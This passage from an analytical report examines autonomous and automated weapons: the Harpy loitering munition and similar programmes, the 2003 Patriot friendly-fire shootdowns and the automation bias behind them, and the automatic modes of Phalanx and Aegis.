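It is less certain whether the crew can call the drone back, but the evidence suggests that they cannot. IAI's brochure describes Harpy as fire-and-forget and as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI also lists an abort function for a later drone, Mini Harpy, but not for Harpy. However, Aviram notes that a radio link is optional for radar-homing munitions, so a Harpy with one is technically possible. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites Paul Scharre, who defines loitering munitions as weapons that find and attack targets without any possibility of human intervention, but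 his definition does not establish what radio equipment Harpy carries.

### Nine hours instead of a few minutes

CEPA argues that Harpy's behaviour remains predictable because the drone cannot learn or change its rules and attacks only within the area and frequencies that a person has chosen. It accepts that some risk of collateral damage remains. CEPA is right about the rules, but the result is harder to predict because it depends on which radars transmit in the area over the next several hours, which the launching crew cannot control.

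Harpy can wait in the air for a radar much longer than HARM can. The table calculates HARM's flight time for each of its two reported ranges, at its minimum speed of 1,200 kilometres an hour and at double that speed, and compares each time with a nine-hour Harpy mission.

| HARM's range and speed | Time in the air | Nine hours is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 90 km at 2,400 km/h | 2.25 minutes | 240 |
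| 90 km at 1,200 km/h | 4.5 minutes | 120 |
| 150 km at 2,400 km/h | 3.75 minutes | 144 |
| 150 km at 1,200 km/h | 7.5 minutes | 72 |

If a HARM covered 90 kilometres in two and a half minutes, the ratio would be a little over 200, near the top of this range. For the older Harpy, which can fly for 2.7 hours, the ratios run from about 22 to 72.

If a friendly air-defence battery is driving at 20 kilometres an hour when the crew launches a HARM, it will move 1.5 kilometres in the four and a half minutes before the missile lands. During a Harpy's flight of up to nine hours, the battery could move as far as 180 kilometres and enter an area that held no friendly forces at launch. The Harpy may well find a radar soon after it arrives, and a commander can reduce the risk by choosing a small area and launching while the intelligence is fresh. But the crew cannot know at launch how long the Harpy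 will wait, so it has to plan for the full nine hours.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. A single Harpy can run for a long time without correction, but it can do only limited damage because it has one warhead, whereas an air-defence battery that misidentifies aircraft can keep firing. The danger grows when a crew launches many Harpys with the same target list, because any error in the list affects every drone. Even if the crew learns of the first wrong strike, it cannot prevent more unless it can recall the other drones.

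### Claims of combat success

Harpy has sold well enough that somebody could have used it this way. Scharre (2018) listed India, Turkey, South Korea and China as buyers, and said China had reportedly copied it. In *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, Lappin quotes an IAI executive who put combined sales of Harpy and its sister drone Harop in the thousands.

Bode and Watts (2023) drew on a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions for their study *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. They noted that many people describe Harpy as an autonomous weapon but, citing the Red Cross, said it remained unclear whether anyone had fielded Harpy or similar systems in an autonomous mode.

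IAI's later statements do not settle this. In its 2025 brochure, IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no war, date or target. It also claims more than 40 years of operational experience, which would put Harpy in service by 1985, although other accounts date its first test to 1989. The Jerusalem Post reported that when IAI announced an American partnership in 2026, an executive called its loitering munitions "combat-proven". That description covers the whole family, including Harop, which has a well-known combat record and an operator who picks the target.

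Wreckage of a Harpy beside a destroyed radar would not show that the drone had found its own target. A crew could launch one at a radar whose position it already knew and set a small search area around it, which would be much like firing a HARM at a known site. Investigators would also need to know what the crew had entered before launch. Without documented attacks, nobody outside the armed forces concerned can estimate how often Harpy hits the wrong emitter.

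### Other ways to outlast a radar

Britain faced the same problem in the 1980s and chose a much shorter wait. In its loiter mode, the ALARM missile climbed to about 13,000 metres. If the target radar had shut down, the missile opened a parachute and sank slowly. If the radar came back on, the missile fired a second motor and attacked. Even if it sank at only 10 metres a second, it would have reached the ground in about 22 minutes. It also came down near the place where the crew had aimed it, so their choice of target still limited where it could attack.

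The Ministry of Defence chose ALARM over the cheaper HARM in 1983 and ordered 750, largely to keep the skills in British industry. The Treasury had wanted HARM. ALARM's waiting mode was expensive because it needed a motor that could burn, pause and burn again. The first design caused so much trouble that the manufacturer replaced it in 1987. The contract price doubled to £400 million, and delivery was two years late, in 1990.

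British aircraft fired 121 ALARMs in the 1991 Gulf War, six over Kosovo and 47 in Iraq in 2003, and used the missile again in Libya in 2011. Britain retired it at the end of 2013. Production had stopped in 1995, so even the newest missiles were about 18 years old by then, and Britain had dropped a plan to fit them to its Typhoon fighters. Britain more likely retired the missile because of its age than because of objections to the waiting mode, especially as Saudi Arabia kept it and used it in Yemen.

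The American project, Tacit Rainbow, was much closer to Harpy. *DOD Acquisition Programs*, a 1989 review by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a missile about two and a half metres long that B-52 bombers would carry. It would fly to a set position, circle there, search for emitters on a list the crew had programmed before launch, and attack them. The Air Force also planned a ground-launched version with the Army, but withdrew from it in 1988.

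Northrop won the development contract in 1981 and was due to finish by July 1983. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991), the Air Force had started without clearly defining what the missile had to do, and the services did not agree on a joint requirement until 1985. The Air Force also had not done the required study of whether the missile was worth its cost. The programme was so secret until 1986 that it did not go through the Pentagon's normal reviews. The Air Force capped the development contract at $372.2 million, and Northrop later estimated that it would exceed the cap by $100 million.

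The Navy withdrew from Tacit Rainbow in April 1989. Only one of the contractor's test flights had fully succeeded, though the Air Force thought this was enough to show the basic design could work. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991) found the missile unreliable in tests and criticised the Air Force for planning production before the missile had performed satisfactorily. The Secretary of Defense had already cancelled the programme in December 1990, but the cancellation is often dated to 1991. GAO estimated the total cost up to 2000 at about $4 billion, most of it for missiles the Air Force never bought.

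In the early 1980s, West Germany and the United States began the work that led to a West German anti-radar drone. The aircraft company Dornier designed a small delta-winged drone that could fly for three hours, and a single truck could carry 18 of them. Crews would load the target data before launch. The drones were meant to attack radars or frighten radar operators into switching them off, and to draw fire away from piloted aircraft. But Dornier never produced a workable seeker, and the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main threat. The project ended in 1994.

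GAO was already writing about the "Israeli-built Harpy" in 1989, so Israel cannot have developed it from the German plans after the cancellation, as some accounts say. Another account traces Harpy to a South African design, which fits the dates.

### Why so few states built one

In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre asked why weapons like Harpy were so rare. Harpy was the only loitering weapon he could find in service that searched a wide area and attacked by itself, though he thought the technology was not very sophisticated and had been available for decades. This rarity did not fit the common assumption that states would readily use simple autonomous weapons where there was little risk of confusion, and that serious legal and moral problems would come only with more sophisticated machines.

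His best example is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy had in service in the 1980s to search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. Officers said the Navy withdrew it in the 1990s because nobody had properly understood how to use it. A ship's crew needed to know roughly where the Soviet ships were to decide where to send the missile, and if they knew that, an ordinary homing missile would do.

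This explanation is convincing for a weapon meant for the open sea but less so for Harpy, because air-defence batteries tend to stay near the cities, bases and troops they protect. Scharre accepts that a longer flight time, or a search area where the enemy is likely to be, would reduce the problem. A Harpy that never finds a signal may still have been useful if radar crews kept their radars off because of it.

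Cost hurt Tacit Rainbow, but the Inspector General blamed vague requirements, weak quality control and poor oversight, which could ruin any missile programme. Loitering munitions are not inherently expensive, and Aviram describes them as cheap to produce in large numbers. States could also avoid the development costs by buying Harpy, as at least four did.

Scharre puts more weight on trust. An operator with a radio link can stop a weapon from hitting friendly forces or civilians, or from wasting an expensive shot. A commander who gives a machine wide freedom to search must trust that it accounts for everything relevant to the attack. Some later designs fit this argument, such as LOCAAS, an American loitering munition from the 1990s. It never entered service, and the version in development in 2014 had a human in the loop.

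Documents from the 1980s record practical objections to Harpy. In 1988 the US Secretary of Defense ordered an evaluation of Harpy as a possible alternative to the ground-launched Tacit Rainbow. Air Force and Army officials told GAO that it did not meet their requirements, because aircraft could not launch it and it did not fit the Army's launcher. They made the same objections to Seek Spinner, a similar American drone that the Pentagon had cancelled in 1984 and Congress had revived. The reports show no sign of doubts about autonomy, though officers may have had some that they did not share with auditors.

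The legal explanation has the least support. Neither Scharre nor the auditors report that a state gave up such a weapon for legal reasons, and an enemy's air-defence radar is a military objective by nature. The harder legal questions are about the radar's surroundings. They arise each time a commander launches the weapon, so they could discourage its use without stopping anyone from building it.

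The German project suggests another answer, that a reliable seeker was harder to build than Scharre supposed. Dornier failed to build one in about a decade. Timing also mattered, because the Soviet threat was fading as these weapons approached production. HARM's success in Iraq came only weeks after Tacit Rainbow ended, which left little reason to revive it.

Such weapons may also be less rare than they were in 2014. Aviram lists imitations or copies of Harpy from Turkey, China, Taiwan, Iran and South Africa, although he assumes most copy the airframe and the general idea and use local electronics. Iran has shown a radar-homing version of its Shahed-238, but he doubts it is operational. Most loitering munitions now on the market work differently. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers generally say an operator authorises each strike and can call it off.

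### Harop and Mini Harpy

IAI made this change in its own product line with Harop, which Scharre calls "Harpy 2". Harop sends video from a camera to an operator, who selects the target. It can stay airborne for at least six hours and has a communication range of about 200 kilometres. Armed forces have used it in several conflicts, including Azerbaijan's wars with Armenian forces and India's clash with Pakistan in 2025.

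Scharre takes Harop as evidence that militaries prefer to keep a person in control. Aviram attributes the operator's role to the limits of software. Matching a radar signal to a stored list is fairly simple, but a weapon with a camera has to pick out a vehicle or building from its background, and affordable software could not do this reliably. A person therefore has to watch the video until the camera has locked on. The camera also lets the operator attack a radar that has switched off, or a missile launcher that never transmits.

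Both explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions. If commanders want a person to choose the target, they will keep the operator as the software improves, but if the operator is there only because the software is poor, better software will make the job unnecessary. Aviram expects the second outcome, with the radio link becoming optional once image recognition is cheap and reliable. The link is also a military weakness because an enemy can jam it.

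Mini Harpy combines the two approaches, with both a radar-homing seeker and a camera that works in visible and infrared light. IAI unveiled it in February 2019, according to Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025* (2025), and showed it again at an American trade fair in October 2025. At the launch, IAI said it weighed 45 kilograms, had a range of 100 kilometres and could fly for two hours. The company now lists a weight of 50 kilograms, the same range and a flight time of at least 80 minutes.

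IAI presented the combination as a gain in human control. Lappin quotes its statement that operators would have control "up to the last moment" and could stop the attack at any stage. But the company also said it had designed the drone for targets that "blink" for a few seconds, and that the drone would destroy them within seconds after they appear. An operator would have very little time to study the video and decide whether to stop such an attack. Mini Harpy can at least break off and attack again, so an operator who is unsure can stop the attack without losing the drone.

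On its current product page, IAI says Mini Harpy can operate with a person in the loop or fully autonomously. The same drone could therefore be under close control on one mission and almost none on the next. An outside inspector could not tell from the drone alone how much control an operator had. A rule that banned Harpy-like hardware would also ban a weapon that an operator can supervise.

The US military is again interested in this kind of weapon. According to TWZ's *Kamikaze Drones That Hunt Electronic Warfare Systems Wanted By SOCOM*, US Special Operations Command has sought a drone that could circle in areas with heavy jamming and carry out a "preplanned autonomous attack on active emitters". OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in June 2026 to make and market Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the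 US military. Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, told The Jerusalem Post that this would be much faster than developing a new weapon. IAI still lists only land and ship launchers for Harpy, so the Air Force's 1989 objection still applies.

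## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

Unlike a crew that has launched a Harpy, a Patriot crew stays at its screens throughout and can hold fire or stop the firing. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews working this way shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was Iraqi.

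### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one by how it flies and whether it answers a coded radio query. The computer shows the soldiers the result as a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a radar-hunting missile. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre, where an officer called the tactical director coordinates them.

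John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a wrong shot would have mattered little. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too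 fast for people to work through each step.

In 2003 the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units, and four allies contributed another 22. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the units' task was to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against radar-hunting missiles. The rules therefore limited Patriot to two classes of target, neither of which included friendly aircraft.

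### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew, on watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for a radar-hunting missile coming straight at them. They queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), the radio system aircraft use to show that they are friendly, and received no reply. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams.

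The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. According to the summary, the Patriot crew had to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile, so people made this mistake with the machine's help. The crew also followed the rules of engagement. An American investigation agreed and found no negligence, and the Army disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

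One of the eight contributory factors the inquiry named was the criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise a radar-hunting missile. The Army had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but more likely to mistake other objects for missiles.

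The rules of engagement were another factor. They let the crew fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria for a radar-hunting missile. The inquiry judged them too weak to prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The rules depended on correct classification, so the crew could follow them and still kill two allies.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and included little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, a missile could have destroyed their radar and possibly killed them while they waited.

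*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had handled the human side of the system, puts the Tornado decision at less than ten seconds, much shorter than the British figure. Hawley does not explain his figure and may have timed only the last step. The British figure is probably the better guide to how long the crew could think about the target, since the inquiry had the flight data and the witnesses.

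The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning here that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no data link of their own and reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

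Two of the factors concerned IFF. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because of its poor communications. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault. It had passed a ground check before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. If the failure disabled both modes, the missing codes made no difference that night, but the inquiry still counted them as a factor because they made an accident more likely.

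The remaining factors were the aircraft's route and its crew's instructions. Planners had written the return procedures without considering the positions or range of the Patriot batteries. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The inquiry also found that the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

The inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, and that the navigator had not switched off the IFF. Early reports had blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft.

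US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, the device that answers IFF queries. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, but it also faulted the criteria, the rules and the training. The British explanation is more convincing, because transponders will sometimes fail in any large air force. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder answers an IFF query, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile.

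Britain could change its own aircraft and procedures but not Patriot. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and for each aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. The inquiry could only recommend that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

### The F-16 that fired back

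On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar about 30 miles (50 kilometres) south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

News reports disagree about the weapon. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), a wire story based on an unnamed official, said that the jet had "bombed" the battery. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* quotes a named Central Command spokesman, Lieutenant Mark Kitchens, who identified the weapon as an AGM-88 HARM. His statement is better evidence because he spoke on the record for the responsible headquarters, and "bombed" may be loose wording. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

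The missile hit the radar the pilot had chosen, unlike the stray missile that reached Sofia. Kitchens said everyone involved had "executed according to their training".

Government Executive adds that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention this. If Government Executive is correct, nobody at the battery was watching when its radar locked on to the jet.

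The National Interest's *Fact* quotes Lambeth's finding that Patriot radars locked on to many allied aircraft during the war. Aircrews dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), turned hard and called the airborne control aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, he named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). More than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day.

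After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard, apparently because they wanted a second check before each shot. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala, flying back to the ship. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile, and its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them. The operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile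 missile". But two radars of the same type, feeding similar software, can make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Central Command's summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to Hawley, the tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, gives a similar account from unnamed sources. The missiles launched before the crew could open the display that would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

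The official finding does not rule out Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to the investigation, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, although the public summary gave no details. If Hawley is right, nobody intended to fire at that moment, and an officer removed the last barrier to an automatic shot without realising it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had decided to fire. The standby rule had put a person back into the process, but the same command now had two different effects, depending on a mode setting that the person might not remember.

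It is also uncertain what the radars had detected. Central Command says operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference between radars created a track where there was no object. The interceptor, a new type that switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, then searched for a ballistic missile and detected White's jet instead. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which would make either account hard to prove.

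Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that unfair and based on hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Aborting helps only if the operators discover their mistake in the seconds the missile is in the air, and these operators believed they had just saved themselves from an attack.

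By Riggs's account, the other F/A-18, flown by White's companion, also began to appear as a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles (160 kilometres) farther south. That crew was also ordered to launch, but they had more time because they were farther from the front. They examined the flight data and did not fire.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition "ruled the skies". In both cases the crews thought they were shooting at missiles. A rule that limits a weapon to one type of target protects everything else only as far as the weapon can tell the types apart. Coyle similarly concluded that Patriot needed much tighter rules of engagement if it could not distinguish a missile from an aeroplane.

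American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,500. A pilot would care more about the second figure, because it measures the risk of being shot down by a Patriot on any one flight.

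A system with a tiny error rate can still fire a large share of its shots at friends if friends greatly outnumber enemies. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friends to enemies in Iraq at 4,000 to 1. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time, assuming that every friendly sortie carries the same risk and that Patriot engages every enemy missile.

| Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Risk per friendly sortie | Expected attacks on friends | Share of all engagements |
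|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 900 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 2,050 | 20 | 69% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

Against 900 enemy missiles, the same system with the same faults would have looked almost perfect. Its designers had prepared for that kind of war, in which an operator who hesitates over each target lets missiles through. With nine enemy missiles, the error rate would have had to be about 22 times lower for only one engagement in a hundred to be friendly fire.

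The figure of one in 20,500 is rough. Many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot, while others passed several batteries. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation much lower. The figure is also based on only two events. Even if they were independent, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. The count excludes near misses, such as the other F/A-18.

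The missile symbols on Patriot screens were probably wrong far more often than the shots were. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, while Fox News reported that Central Command said Iraq fired 17 missiles at Kuwait. The comparison is loose, because several radars may have tracked each real missile, but it suggests that a crew who saw a missile symbol in that war should have suspected an error first.

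### Why the crews trusted the screen

Some people in the Army knew about the false tracks before the invasion. Riggs describes an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, bursting into a command post in Kuwait and shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told him they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. According to an internal Army report that appeared on a public website by mistake, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, but nobody had told units in Kuwait. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, complained that nobody had warned the aircrews either.

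The Defense Science Board called Patriot's performance against missiles "a substantial success" and identified three shortfalls behind the friendly fire. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Air-defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board recommended fixing IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

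Hawley studied the third shortfall in detail. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the research laboratory how Patriot had reached this point. He complained that operators showed a "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed specialists and observed crews in training.

Their answer, which Hawley set out in 2007, centres on automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. He traces it to decisions that developers and commanders made over many years. As engineers automated more of Patriot, operators kept only the tasks the computer could not handle, and nobody worked out whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, but the training courses did not cover this. Developers assumed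 that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could.

Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War left the Army complacent about the automatic mode, according to Hawley, despite anecdotal reports of near misses. Congress's auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to Fox News. After the war, the Army shortened crew training and put less experienced people in the control stations. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in 2003, officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

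Crews practised fixed routines until they could perform them quickly, and the Army counted them as ready for combat. Army investigators criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

Automation bias is easier to see in the F/A-18 shootdown than in the Tornado one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado first queried it by IFF, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the missile symbol on their display. With no data link and a minute to decide, even a sceptical crew might have fired. In the F/A-18 case, speed data that could have exposed the error were available, and the crew farther south used them. But that crew also had more time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of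 trust in the system. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had taught them to do.

He has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. However, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system.

### What the Army changed

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. The units fired no more missiles during the invasion. Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile may arrive before the approval does. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

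The crews had also stopped trusting their displays. The day after the F/A-18 was shot down, Riggs reports, the battery that had fired on it saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once and lost contact with the command centre. Its officers believed they had authority to shoot but held fire because they did not trust the system. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If even one had been a real missile, the same distrust could have led to many deaths.

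Other changes took longer. The Army wrote new software to correct faults that had appeared in Iraq. It also considered two people in a truck too few to make firing decisions, so it tried giving those decisions to a larger command post modelled on a warship's combat information centre. Hawley's team took part in the operational test, which followed crew training from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Simulated friendly fire, and conditions that could lead to it, were still "all-too-frequent".

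The crews had attended their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test could not show whether poor results came from the new software, the crews or both. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators of the upgraded system needed more than the existing training gave them. Hawley writes that the request to release the software still mostly left out these human problems. This was partly because evaluators could require a plan to fix faulty equipment but not faulty training.

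By 2017, Hawley reported some improvements. The Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong and had added more oversight before firing. Trainees practised on cases like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classification. But courses were not much longer, operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert, and the same kinds of error still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

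Junior officers can still hold key posts in Patriot crews. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* quotes General Caine on the crews who defended Al Udeid air base against Iranian missiles in 2025. He asked his audience to picture a first lieutenant of 25 or 26 as tactical director, after long deployments spent waiting for an attack. The tactical director gave the order in the F/A-18 case, though an officer's youth does not prove inexperience.

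The war with Iran has brought more friendly fire, but these incidents provide little evidence of whether the changes to Patriot worked. On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missiles fired from the ground, but Central Command did not specify the type of weapon. Sources cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Central Command attributed the loss of an American F-16 on 4 December to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

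## Automatic defences on warships: Phalanx and Aegis

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A warship's crew can have less, because some anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves and stay below the horizon for most of their flight. Western navies began to look for defences after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967. Much of the effort went into jamming and short-range interceptors, according to Naval Gazing's *Phalanx* (2021). The early interceptors were crude, so the US Navy also ordered a gun as a last resort. It needed the gun urgently, so it chose an existing six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon.

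That gun, fitted with its own radar and computer, became Phalanx. Aegis is a much larger system that links a powerful radar, computers and long-range missiles on cruisers and destroyers.

### How many seconds a crew has

Radar waves bend slightly around the Earth, so a ship can detect an object a little beyond the visible horizon. The greatest detection distance in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√a + √m), where a is the height of the antenna and m the height of the missile, both in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres. The table shows how long the missile then takes to reach the ship at two example speeds, just below the speed of sound and about 2.6 times that speed.

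| Missile's speed | Horizon to ship | Last 10 km | Last 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 92 seconds | 33 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 900 metres a second | 31 seconds | 11 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. To hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second, they must launch within about 70 seconds of the slower missile crossing the horizon, or within 20 seconds for the faster one. To leave time for a second shot, they must fire the first sooner. Raising the antenna to 30 metres adds only 14 seconds against the slower missile and fewer than five against the faster one. A gun with a range of 2 kilometres has a few seconds to engage the missile, too few for anyone to study the target.

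These figures assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, the aircraft fired from about 12 miles (19 kilometres) away. The slower missile in the table would cover that distance in about a minute. The first warning apparently came seconds before the missile struck, and the ship's Phalanx did not stop it. American commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

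### Deciding before the target appears

In automatic mode, Phalanx can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, as Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, how fast, and whether its path threatens the ship. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF) to query the object, so a friendly aircraft on a threatening path can meet the same criteria as a missile.

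The crew can also set Phalanx to automatic and still prevent it from firing. When the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

Aegis offers its operators more choices. A Navy training text, *Fire Control Systems*, explains that they control the software with "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A statement may make the system label a target, sound an alert or launch a missile. Scharre, who has watched Aegis crews train, describes four settings, from manual control to Auto-Special, in which the system fires at any target that meets the conditions unless somebody stops it.

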